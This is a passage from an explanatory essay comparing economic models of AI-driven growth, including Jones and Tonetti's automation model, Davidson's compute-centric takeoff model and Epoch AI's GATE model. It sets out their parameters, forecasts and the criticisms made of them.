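Firms switch a task to a machine when the machine costs the same as the worker, so the gain comes only later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950 but the existing machines had kept improving, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then. The estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgements of how fast tasks were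 automated. If the true pace was half that, the minimum gap would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

In a March 2026 draft that they label preliminary, Jones and Tonetti simulate how this process continues in the future. In their simulations, machines also take over research tasks, so more automation leads to more ideas, which lead to better machines. In the cautious scenario, machines keep improving at their historical pace. Growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

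The other scenario assumes that machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth begins at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Because growth starts at twice its historical rate, the scenario is better read as a test of how the model behaves than as a forecast.

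What decides whether growth eventually explodes in this model is the strength of the feedback between automation and ideas. Jones and Tonetti call it Φ and approximate it as

Φ ≈ (*h* + *x* × 1/(1 − σ)) ÷ *g*

where *h* is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, *x* is now the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and *g* is current growth of output. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. With *h* at 0.5%, *x* at 1.7%, σ at 0.3 and *g* at 3%, it comes to almost exactly 1. The full calibration gives 0.95 for the cautious scenario and 2.06 for the computer one.

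At 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but only after a very long transition. An elasticity of 0.35 would be enough to push Φ past 1. Jones's work therefore gives little support to the claim that bottlenecks rule out an explosion. He argues that they would slow one, since even with Φ at 2 the weak links take about 40 years to disappear.

Jones and Tonetti also vary how automation ends. In one case machines eventually do every task, in another they approach that point without ever reaching it, and in the third 3% of tasks stay with people for good. In the third case, growth eventually drops to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at their tasks. In the cautious scenario, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, such as comforting a confused patient with dementia through the night. Whether AI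 could ever do such tasks matters a great deal for the distant future but makes almost no difference to growth in the 2030s.

The numbers have changed between versions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites 4% higher output by 2040 and an explosion that might be detectable after 2100. Jones's May slides give slightly higher growth than the March draft in the cautious scenario, and they raise 2040 growth in the fast scenario from just under 10% to 13%. Revisions this large within two months are a reason to give the exact figures little weight, but growth does not reach 30% by 2040 in any version.

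### If AI can eventually do everything essential

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, starts from the opposite assumption in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model, AI can do any human task given enough computing power, and he examines which tasks the economy will choose to automate. He separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. As Bara (2025) restates the definition in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, a task is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless either the amount of that task or the value of doing a little more of it also grows without limit. All other work is supplementary. Output can keep growing without more of it, so the economy may leave some of it to people.

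A bottleneck task becomes more valuable as the rest of the economy grows, until automating it is worthwhile however much computing power that takes. In Restrepo's model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated. Output then grows in line with the supply of computing power, and wages settle at the cost of the computing power that would replace a worker. Because that supply keeps growing, labour's share of income falls towards zero even if many people still have jobs.

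Bara changes one assumption, so that some physical bottlenecks stay beyond AI's reach however much computing power there is. Labour then keeps a positive share of income. Output still grows in his formula, but more slowly than computing power. If cognitive and physical work each have an exponent of one half, 20% growth in computing power produces 10% growth in output. This result assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the two kinds of work. With a lower elasticity, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at the physical tasks, as in Jones and Tonetti's case of permanent weak links.

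Restrepo's argument is about the long run and is compatible with Jones's. Restrepo and Jones both expect the bottlenecks to disappear if machines can eventually do the tasks that cause them. But Restrepo's model, as Bara presents it, has no timetable, and the dispute about explosive growth in the next decade or two is almost entirely about timing.

### The dispute over ρ

Direct evidence on ρ is thin because nobody has measured how easily tasks across a whole economy substitute for one another. Economists instead use the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of the literature with a mean estimate of 0.3, and recent papers that find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits on σ because firms can also hand new tasks over to machines when machines become cheaper, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than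 the tasks are. If they are right, Davidson's σ of two thirds is near the top of the plausible range. Davidson calls his evidence on bottlenecks only weakly relevant.

The historical accounting provides another check on ρ. In Jones and Tonetti's model, steady automation raises labour productivity each year by the automation rate multiplied by 1 + 1/(−ρ), the same exponent as in Davidson's upper bound. With their ρ this is 1.43 × 1.7%, or 2.4% a year, close to the 2.3% they measure. With Davidson's ρ it is 3 × 1.7%, or 5.1%. To match the measured growth, people or technology other than automation would then have had to get worse by more than 2% a year, which is hard to believe. But if the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, Davidson's value would fit well. The record favours a tighter bottleneck than Davidson assumes, but only to the extent that ChatGPT's account of who did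 which tasks in 1950 is reliable.

Past estimates of the elasticity may be a poor guide because most come from fairly small changes in wages and prices. Applying them to a ten-thousandfold fall in the cost of some tasks assumes that the elasticity stays constant over a range no one has observed. Firms might redesign their products and methods to use more of whatever had become almost free, which would raise the effective elasticity. They could also find that the last few human tasks are harder to do without than earlier ones were.

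Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, argues instead that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour. If robots can do general work as well as a typical person, which the author expects around 2030, investment can expand the capacity to do every human task on Jones's list, though energy might still be scarce. The post also argues that AI systems whose learning carries over from one task to another have broken the old trend, and that Jones's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too early to show it. It cites the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

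The reply's logic is right. A low ρ in the CES function restrains growth only while some tasks stay scarce, and Jones and Tonetti's own model produces explosive growth when none do. The reply's evidence is weaker, because METR's measure covers only work done on a computer, and the claim that the trend extends to physical tasks is a prediction about robots.

Erdil and Besiroglu objected in 2023 that many people who argue from bottlenecks never say how much growth a bottleneck would allow. Jones and Tonetti have since given such a figure. If displaced workers find other jobs, a 30% jump in output requires AI to take over between 8% and 23% of human tasks in a single year, depending on ρ. The average since 1950 is 1.7% a year, so automation would have to go about five to fourteen times as fast. A better estimate of ρ would narrow that range, but even at the low end, explosive growth would require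 automation to speed up sharply.

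## Tom Davidson's compute-centred takeoff model

In Davidson's 2023 model, automation speeds up far beyond its historical rate of 1.7% of remaining tasks a year. The share of cognitive tasks that AI can readily automate rises from 20% to 100% in a median of about three years. Automation is this fast because Davidson ties it to the computing power that companies use to train AI, which they can increase much faster than an economy normally grows. Each increase lets AI do more tasks, including the work of improving AI.

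The model builds on Bio Anchors, a 2020 framework by Ajeya Cotra that uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. Davidson's short post *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes two main changes to that framework. In Davidson's model, spending on AI speeds up as AGI gets closer, and AI starts automating research before it can do everything. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a website where readers can change the inputs and see the results. Epoch AI also wrote the code and ran the simulations for Davidson.

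### The order of the calculation

The model counts computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. Better algorithms can train an equally capable AI with fewer operations, so Davidson uses effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

*effective compute in the largest training run* = *software* × *FLOP per dollar* × *dollars spent*

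Software here means the efficiency of training algorithms compared with those of 2020. If a later algorithm needs a tenth of the computation, each FLOP counts as ten. In every time step, the model does the following:

1. It multiplies the three terms to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. It converts that amount into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform, and checks that there are enough chips to run the copies needed. There usually are.
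3. It hands those tasks to AI in three places: the general economy, hardware research and software research. People move to the remaining tasks, and output and research rise by amounts within the bounds described in the previous section.
4. It works out how far the extra research improves chips and algorithms, and how much more the larger economy spends on computing.
5. It starts the next step with higher values for all three terms.

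In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. A plumber's diagnosis of a fault and choice of repair count, but the physical repair does not. To calculate the share of tasks, he weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. To automate a task, AI must do more of it in total than people did. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI must write more than a billion equally good ones.

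World GDP was about $100 trillion at the time and workers receive about half of it, so Davidson values automating 20% of cognitive tasks at roughly $10 trillion a year. He estimated that AI in 2023 could readily automate less than 1% of these tasks. The 20% starting point is a matter of judgement. A single success such as self-driving vehicles might reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

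### The compute needed for AGI, and the effective FLOP gap

Davidson's best guess is that training AGI with the algorithms of 2020 would take 10^36 FLOP, about 300 billion times the 3 × 10^24 FLOP he gives for a large training run already completed. Better algorithms and cheaper computation would make up much of the difference. The estimate assumes that 2020 algorithms could have produced AGI with enough computation, and therefore that AGI requires no fundamentally new approach.

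The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson puts it at 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so 10^32 FLOP would be enough to train the 20% AI. He considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

Davidson judged that a training run 300 times larger than the biggest of the time, or about 10^27 effective FLOP, would still not produce AI able to perform 20% of tasks. So the gap is at most nine orders of magnitude if AGI takes 10^36. He based a smaller estimate on OpenAI's language models. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them. Together, they would multiply compute by 90,000, or about five orders of magnitude.

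Comparisons between human brains suggest that the gap is about two orders of magnitude of training compute. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher on average. Making a brain ten times larger would take about 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add 120 points, and Davidson thinks this would be enough to cross the gap. An AI model ten times larger might need 100 times as much training compute. Davidson admits that this is a heroic extrapolation. It also ignores how uneven AI's abilities are, since a system that is excellent at some tasks and useless at others could automate a lot of work long before it was as capable as a person.

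The difficulty of splitting up jobs also suggests a smaller gap. If firms have to redesign a job before AI can do part of it, AI that can readily do 20% of the work may have to be almost good enough to do all of it. But the gap could exceed five orders of magnitude if AI has to train on month-long projects to do the hardest tasks, while ten-second problems are enough for the first 20%. None of this evidence measures the gap directly, and Davidson's figure of four orders of magnitude is a compromise between estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

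### Investors wake up, and research pays off

Davidson assumes that investment accelerates when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, a point he calls "wake-up". World spending on AI chips then doubles about every three years. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. He bases these rates on the growth of the semiconductor industry, the time needed to build a chip factory and the wartime expansion of munitions production. Spending on a single run can eventually reach about 1% of world GDP, although in most simulations AGI arrives first.

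Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research doubles FLOP per dollar about five times, and that the same increase for software research doubles the efficiency of algorithms 1.25 times. Both figures are far above the 0.32 doublings that Bloom and colleagues found for productivity in the whole American economy.

Even with such high returns, FLOP per dollar doubles only about every three years at first. Annual spending on hardware research grows by 17% a year after wake-up, but cumulative spending grows more slowly because it already includes decades of earlier research. Its growth passes 10% a year only after about eight years. If cumulative spending also grew by 17% a year, FLOP per dollar would double every ten months.

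Software research grows faster, with cumulative spending rising by about 25% a year after wake-up. Multiplying this by 1.25 gives software growth of 31% a year, or a doubling every 2.2 years. In most of the measurements Davidson found, algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years, but he cautiously assumed 2.5 years because progress towards AGI might be slower than on the tasks researchers had measured. He calculates that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

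### Eight years, five years and three years

Davidson first estimates how fast takeoff would be if AI did nothing to speed it up. After wake-up, effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Once the run uses as large a share of the world's chips as it can, growth falls to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. In his best-guess case, the rising share of chips accounts for one of the four orders of magnitude in the gap. The other three take about eight years at the slower rate. A gap of only two orders of magnitude would take two or three years, because the rising share would account for half of it.

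The full model includes delays and bottlenecks that this simple calculation ignores, and they lengthen takeoff to about 12 years. Automation then shortens it by a factor of about 2.5, to five years. Automation multiplies the effect of extra human investment. If investment doubles the people and equipment in chip research and AI doubles what they get done, research effort rises fourfold. In the model, research tasks are also somewhat easier to automate than other work, so AI may be doing 40% of research by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the economy.

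The three-year figure comes from a Monte Carlo analysis, which ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. The median gap across these runs is 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of four, partly because a large gap is impossible if AGI is fairly easy to train. Davidson also redrew inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. These changes reduce the median takeoff to about four years. In some runs AI research is much easier to automate than other work, which lowers the median to about three. The drop from five years to three therefore depends on which combinations of inputs he allowed and involves no new evidence about any single input.

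Davidson also ran the simulations with a lower estimate of the compute needed for AGI (a median of about 10^31 FLOP). The table shows both sets of results. The takeoff times apply to runs that reach full automation before 2100.

| Percentile | Takeoff, main inputs | Full automation, main inputs | Takeoff, lower requirements | Full automation, lower requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 2029 | 0.5 years | 2027 |
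| 20th | 1.2 years | 2032 | 0.7 years | 2028 |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 2043 | 1.7 years | 2033 |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 2070 | 3.9 years | 2044 |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 2100 or later | 6.1 years | 2054 |

With the lower requirements, 10% of runs reach full automation by the start of 2027. AI at the end of 2026 cannot readily automate all cognitive work, so those runs were wrong. Excluding them and interpolating between the remaining percentiles gives about a 7% chance that full automation arrives during 2027. The same method with the main inputs gives a 2% to 3% chance. Both figures use Davidson's 2023 inputs, updated only for the fact that full automation has not yet happened.

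The compute needed for AGI affects takeoff speed more than any other input, and the gap has the second-largest effect. The compute requirement affects the date less than one might expect, because much of the model's growth is exponential. With a requirement of 10^33 FLOP and a gap of three orders of magnitude, full automation arrives in 2038. With 10^36 FLOP and a gap of four, it arrives in 2044, and with 10^39 FLOP and a gap of six, in 2050. In these scenarios, each thousandfold increase in the requirement delays full automation by about six years.

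Letting AI think for longer could bring the date forward by about another five years. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson expects plenty of computing power to be available for this, because a world able to train AGI with 10^36 FLOP could run about 10 trillion copies of it.

### What happens to world output

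Davidson reports the median doubling times of GWP, software and FLOP per dollar at several points before full automation. The table adds the annual growth rate that each GWP doubling time implies.

| Years before full automation | GWP doubles in | GWP growth per year | Software doubles in | FLOP per dollar doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% | 2.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
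| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 170% | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |

Growth passes the 30% threshold about two years before AI can do all cognitive work. Each number is a separate median across the runs, so the rows together do not describe any single run.

Davidson warns that the GWP growth rates are very probably too high, because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it. At 170% growth, the world would produce almost 2.7 times as much as a year earlier.

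The full *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes capability takeoff (how quickly AI's abilities improve) from impact takeoff (how quickly AI changes the world). Impact takeoff could be slower than capability takeoff if regulation kept very capable AI out of most workplaces for decades. It could also be faster if firms took years to adopt early systems but only weeks to adopt later ones. Davidson thinks impact takeoff probably matters more, but considers his framework more reliable for capability takeoff. His three-year median forecast is for capability takeoff, not for the time growth would take to rise from 3% to 30%.

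Davidson suggests measuring impact takeoff by the time it takes annual growth in world GDP to rise from 5% to 20%, or by comparing the speed of successive doublings of output. The researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. In the data Davidson uses, each of the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 was two to three times as fast as the one before, but none since has been even twice as fast. His best guess is that AI will bring a couple of doublings that are each three or four times as fast as the one before, a sharper acceleration than the Industrial Revolution brought in these data.

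### The sixfold ceiling

Davidson guesses that unlimited AGIs would raise GDP only about sixfold without additional capital, because his full model reserves some tasks for machinery and equipment. A building firm with unlimited expert advice still needs cranes and concrete. He guesses that the limit for hardware research is about a hundredfold. In a footnote in the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he puts the limit for GDP at about fourfold if both technology and capital are held fixed.

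Under Jones and Tonetti's formula for an infinitely productive part of the economy, this ceiling is sensitive to capital's initial share of income and to ρ. With Davidson's ρ of −0.5, the ceiling is four if capital's share is 50% and about six if it is 41%. With Jones and Tonetti's ρ of −2.3, a 41% share gives a ceiling of only about 1.5.

A sixfold rise leaves plenty of room for explosive growth. It is enough for nearly seven years of growth at 30% a year, though if it took two decades, growth would average only about 9%. The ceiling also rises in proportion to capital. In the earlier example, an automated economy with a saving rate of 25% grew by 3% a year. If unlimited AGIs multiplied its output per unit of capital by six, the same saving rate would make capital and output grow by about 45% a year. A fourfold gain would give 28%, and a 1.5-fold gain only about 7%.

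If Davidson's guess is right, a shortage of physical capital would therefore not prevent explosive growth, but a tighter bottleneck would prevent it unless technology also improved. The calculation assumes that the economy can turn savings into factories and power stations without long delays. In software research, the corresponding bottleneck is computing power for experiments, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines in more detail.

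### Davidson's omissions and adjusted probabilities

The model's lack of deployment lags affects its forecasts for AI as well as for GWP. If firms are slow to use early AI, it does less to speed up research and chip production, and AGI arrives later. Davidson expects shorter delays in those two fields than elsewhere, because they don't deal directly with customers and would face fewer regulations. The assumption that displaced workers start new jobs at once also overstates how many people are available to improve AI.

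The model omits the data and simulated environments that AI training needs in addition to computation. High-quality data may be hard to increase because its supply, unlike that of computing power, was not already doubling every one to three years. The model also leaves out companies' reasons for investing. Davidson's equations make spending rise at wake-up whether or not a company in that position would expect a profit.

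In the model, AI's abilities also improve smoothly with effective compute, though a sudden jump could carry AI across even a wide gap in months. Davidson thinks there is about a 6% chance of a jump around human level equivalent to more than ten years of earlier progress. But AI took decades to go from beginner to champion at chess and Go, which is a reason to doubt that it will cross the human range in most paid work within ten years. Davidson suggests several explanations for the slow progress in these games, including slower growth of investment in game-playing AI, and says the question needs more research.

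To allow for these omissions, he added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff within a year and otherwise made takeoff about 30% longer.

| Percentile | Monte Carlo | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20th | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 20 years |

The adjustments offset each other, so the median hardly moves, but the range becomes much wider. Davidson made the adjustments by eye and said his probabilities were still changing a great deal.

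### Outside criticism

Trent Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) accepts that AI, investment and research reinforce one another, but gives five reasons to expect later dates. Two concern AI itself. Kannegieter argues that training data may get worse as AI-written text fills the internet and copyright lawsuits restrict access to books. He also argues that AI lacked the abstract reasoning needed for jobs where mistakes are dangerous. The data argument doesn't depend on a particular generation of models, but the reasoning argument relies on tests of models available by 2023, so it is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

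Kannegieter's third argument is that automation would raise GDP by less than the model predicts. He imagines a bank that replaces a trader who brings in $150,000 a year and earns $100,000 with software that brings in $140,000 and needs no salary. The bank makes more profit even though the software brings in less than the trader did, which contradicts Davidson's assumption that AI does at least as much of a task as the people it replaces. But if the trader produces more than $10,000 a year in another job, total output still rises. The example therefore matters mainly when displaced workers stay unemployed or move to much worse jobs. Kannegieter cites evidence that telephone operators who lost their jobs to automation in the 20th century were more likely than their peers to be in lower-paid work ten years later.

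The fourth argument concerns the parallelisation penalty, which accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. The model raises research effort to the power of 0.7, so doubling the number of researchers makes research about 1.6 times as fast. Kannegieter argues that the study Davidson cites supports an exponent nearer 0.1, which would make research only about 7% faster. With Davidson's other best guesses, including longer thinking time for AI, the lower exponent delays full automation from 2040 to 2045.

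A reply under the review argues that an AI assistant that doubles each researcher's speed should not face the same penalty as a second researcher. This is convincing while AI helps people with their existing projects, but less so once many AI researchers work alongside one another, unless they coordinate much better than people do.

Finally, Kannegieter argues that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could destroy the factories of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. He estimates the delay at about 20 months. That would matter for a forecast about 2027 but would hardly affect the model's long-run result.

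The essay *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* draws on views from inside the semiconductor industry. It accepts abstract economic models for long-range forecasts but criticises Davidson's and Cotra's for treating some of their most important parameters only briefly.

Another problem is how the model derives the other levels of automation from its two main estimates. The code places each level at a fixed fraction of the effective FLOP gap, measured in orders of magnitude. With the best-guess inputs, AI can do 5% of tasks at about 4 × 10^30 FLOP and half of them at about 5 × 10^33. If someone sets the AGI requirement to 10^39 FLOP but keeps the estimate of 10^32 for the first 20% of tasks, the compute required for 5% falls by a factor of about 12, even though nothing has been learned about easy tasks. Investors in the model then wake up to AI's potential earlier.

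This weakens Davidson's conclusion that, for a given AGI requirement, a wider gap slows takeoff but brings AGI sooner. It makes sense for AGI to arrive somewhat sooner, since AI that can do useful work earlier can also help with research earlier. But the effect is larger because the code also lowers the compute requirements of the easiest tasks whenever the gap widens.

### The inputs compared with progress since 2023

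Algorithms seem to have improved much faster than in Davidson's best guess. A later discussion of the model, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, estimates that training an AI to a given level of capability took about a tenth as much physical compute in 2024 as in 2022. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every seven months, compared with every 2.2 years after wake-up in the model.

Computing capacity is also growing faster than in the model. There, FLOP per dollar and spending on chips each double about every three years after wake-up, so total capacity doubles in about 18 months. Trammell and Korinek put the doubling time for the total capacity of Nvidia's chips at ten months as of early 2026.

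Together, the faster rates would raise effective compute by almost 0.9 orders of magnitude a year. The three orders of magnitude that took eight years in Davidson's simple calculation would then take about three and a half years, without counting any speedup from automation. This estimate may be too short, because chip production may not keep doubling every ten months and software gains on existing tasks might not carry over to AGI, which is why Davidson chose a low rate for software.

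Rapid growth in AI investment may also have begun earlier than Davidson assumed, before AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. By October 2026, AI investment was large enough for the IMF to name it as a support for world growth. No official statistic shows whether AI has reached the 6% threshold, and the full *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that most of its measures of capability are hard to observe directly. If the boom began below 6%, the model's dates should be earlier. But faster spending doesn't show whether 10^36 FLOP would be enough to train AGI.

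World output growth adds little evidence about how close full automation is. Taken literally, the table of doubling times would place an economy growing at 3.1%, the IMF's forecast for 2026, about ten years before full automation. But if AI takes as long to deploy as earlier technologies did, growth could be just as ordinary when full automation is much closer.

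## The GATE model and its figure of 23% growth for 2027

Davidson's model assumes a path for spending on AI. In 2025 Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model that instead works out how much spending would be worthwhile (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025). With the default settings, the model's world economy grows by 23% in 2027. That is below the 30% threshold for explosive growth, but more than seven times the 3.1% that the IMF forecast for 2026.

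### From investment to output

GATE has three modules. The compute module turns money into effective compute. Money can buy chips, research into better chips, or research into better algorithms. Better algorithms improve every chip already running, while better designs improve only the chips that factories make afterwards. The effective compute available to the world, *C*, therefore changes each year by

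*g* × *C* − 0.3 × *C* + *I* × *H* × *S*

where *g* is the growth rate of software efficiency, *I* is investment in new chips, *H* is the computation that a dollar buys, and *S* is software efficiency. The middle term is there because 30% of the hardware wears out each year.

Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs extra, since chip factories take about two years to build. With the default settings, adding half the world's existing stock in one year raises the price per chip to almost four times the normal level, and doubling the stock raises it to ten times.

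The automation module follows Davidson in linking the compute used in training to the share of tasks that AI can do. Training AI that can do every task takes 10^36.5 effective FLOP, close to his 10^36, but GATE's tasks include physical as well as cognitive work. The simulation starts in 2025 with 10% of tasks already automated. The share begins to rise when effective compute reaches about a millionth of the full requirement, and each tenfold increase after that adds about 15 percentage points. Running the AI for longer on each task can make up for a training run up to about 300 times too small.

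GATE divides compute between training and running "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. That requirement ranges from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest.

The macroeconomic module combines human and digital workers with ordinary capital:

*Y* = *A* × *T*^0.65 × *K*^0.35

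Here *T* is the combined labour of people and AI across all tasks, and productivity, *A*, is constant. The tasks combine through a CES function with ρ = −0.65. This value implies a slightly tighter bottleneck than Davidson assumes and a much looser one than Jones and Tonetti assume.

An imaginary planner then divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research to maximise people's welfare from consumption over their lifetimes. Welfare a year later counts for 5% less, and an extra dollar is worth about 37% as much to a household that has become twice as rich. Both settings discourage giving up consumption today for a wealthier future. No formula gives the best plan, so a computer starts with a guess for every year and keeps adjusting it until welfare stops rising.

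Unlike the investors in Davidson's equations, GATE's planner responds to returns, which is an improvement. But it knows from the first day that AI will eventually do every task and how much compute this will take. No company or government has this foresight, which strongly affects the early years of the simulation.

### The default results

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the model exceeds 20% a year when AI has automated only about 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it has automated about 50% to 70%. They had expected explosive growth eventually, but not so long before full automation. Growth usually still accelerated greatly with much tighter bottlenecks. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), puts growth while automation is under way at 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year.

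These results require very fast automation. The calculation here assumes that AI does as much of each automated task as is useful and that the capital stock stays the same. With GATE's settings, automating a share *x* of the remaining human tasks then multiplies output by (1/(1 − *x*))^1.65 if the displaced workers move to other tasks, and by 1/(1 − *x*) if they cannot. The table shows the share of remaining tasks that AI would have to automate in a year for a given growth rate.

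| Growth in the year | Workers change tasks | Workers cannot change tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| 12% | 6.6% | 10.7% |
| 23% | 11.8% | 18.7% |
| 30% | 14.7% | 23.1% |

New capital would reduce these shares somewhat, but growth of 23% would still need automation at up to seven times the historical pace of 1.7% a year. The 3% row is close to what that historical pace would give, so GATE's bottleneck settings are not obviously too generous, and the unusual part is the speed of automation.

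Potlogea and Ho call the 2027 figure extremely unlikely to be correct and the default path "far too aggressive to be plausible". The hosts of a podcast episode about the model, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, were similarly incredulous. Epoch AI's documentation describes the results as conditional forecasts of what would follow if the assumptions held, not as Epoch AI's own predictions. The model is meant to show the general pattern of automation and growth, such as whether growth can accelerate before AI does everything.

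The documentation also warns that investment near the start of a simulation can differ greatly from observed investment, and that the model probably does badly once automation is nearly complete. Since 2027 is only the simulation's third year, the 23% comes from the early period, where GATE is known to fit poorly. In a post about a year after the release, Epoch AI also mentioned more than forty parameters and optional additions that can make the simulation especially unstable numerically.

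### Three additions to slow the model down

Epoch AI built three optional additions to GATE that make its results less extreme. Potlogea and Ho left them out of the default because adding obstacles until the output looks reasonable can amount to choosing the answer in advance.

**Uncaptured returns to research.** A company that finds a better algorithm earns only part of its value, because competitors copy it. The first addition therefore divides effective research spending by a constant, which Potlogea and Ho set at 10. GATE's equations raise research spending to the power of 0.14, so dividing it by ten slows the improvement of chips and algorithms by only about 28%. The *GATE* paper's appendix and the documentation describe the addition differently. In the appendix, the planner underestimates the returns to research and never revises the plan, but research remains as productive as before.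 In the documentation, the real returns fall too.

The second addition models investor uncertainty by having the planner assign a 50% chance to automation stopping at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance to it reaching 100%. This makes early investment riskier. But full automation is always the true outcome in these runs, and the planner learns this once AI passes 30% of tasks. The runs can therefore show automation being delayed, but not what would happen if it stopped at 30%.

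**Workers who cannot change tasks.** The third addition ties each worker permanently to one task, so an accountant whose work AI takes over no longer produces anything. This is more restrictive than any real labour market, and it reduces how much automation raises output. Increasing the share of automated tasks from 10% to 40%, again without new capital, would raise output by up to 95% if workers could move freely, but only by 50% if they could not.

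With all three additions, growth is still 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho compare the 12% to the best years of the East Asian economies in the 20th century. This is much slower than the default, but according to the table above, 12% growth with immobile workers still requires AI to take over up to 11% of the remaining tasks in a year, about six times the historical pace. The additions mostly reduce what the economy gains from fast automation and do much less to test whether automation would be fast.

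### The investment puzzle

Automation is fast in GATE because the planner invests so much in AI. The best plan spends about $25 trillion on it in 2025, or 24% of GWP. (The launch announcement three months earlier put the figure at nearly $20 trillion, or 20%.) The world saves about 27% of its output, so AI would take almost all the money that now pays for houses, roads and factories. The model's estimate of actual spending on AI computing in 2024 is $200 billion, and OpenAI's data-centre project, Stargate, was a $500 billion commitment. AI investment has grown since then but is still far below a quarter of world output.

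The planner spends this much because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all their work, reaching that point a year sooner might be worth tens of trillions of dollars. Paying several times the normal price to get chips early is then rational.

Potlogea and Ho tried to close the gap with the first two additions. Allowing for uncaptured returns to research barely changed the model's investment for 2025, but adding investor uncertainty cut it from 24% of gross world product to about 15%. That is still around $16 trillion, or about 80 times the 2024 figure.

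They offer several other explanations and do not settle on one:

- Investors may expect governments to restrict the use of AI or to tax away unusually high profits.
- Nobody knows what it will cost to automate physical work, which needs robots.
- People may dislike risks they cannot quantify, assume that the future will resemble the present, or copy what other investors do.
- The model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

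If investors are merely cautious or conformist, GATE's assumptions about what AI can do could be right and only its timing wrong. Potlogea and Ho lean slightly toward this view, and take the model's results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, setting aside the harm AI might cause. If investors have instead noticed that robots will be expensive or that customers will be slow to adopt AI, then the model's returns are too high, and so is its growth. GATE can't be used to tell which case is true, because it has no market prices or interest rates to compare with real ones.

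Under any of these explanations, the 23% figure for 2027 is unsupported, because it depends on investment that did not happen. The growth rates at each level of automation are also less reliable. Moving from 10% to 30% of tasks automated raises output by at most about 51% before any new capital is added. A 51% rise averages 23% a year if it takes two years, but only 4% a year if it takes ten. The result that growth exceeds 20% at 30% automation therefore also depends on the planner's spending.

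However, the shortfall in computing power is smaller than the shortfall in money. In GATE, extra chips become so expensive when the stock is already growing very fast that a hundred times the spending buys only about three times as many. Real investors who spend a small fraction of the planner's budget would still get a substantial part of the compute. Low investment is a strong reason to expect automation to come later than in the default path, but not to expect it to proceed a hundred times more slowly.

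### Criticism from both sides

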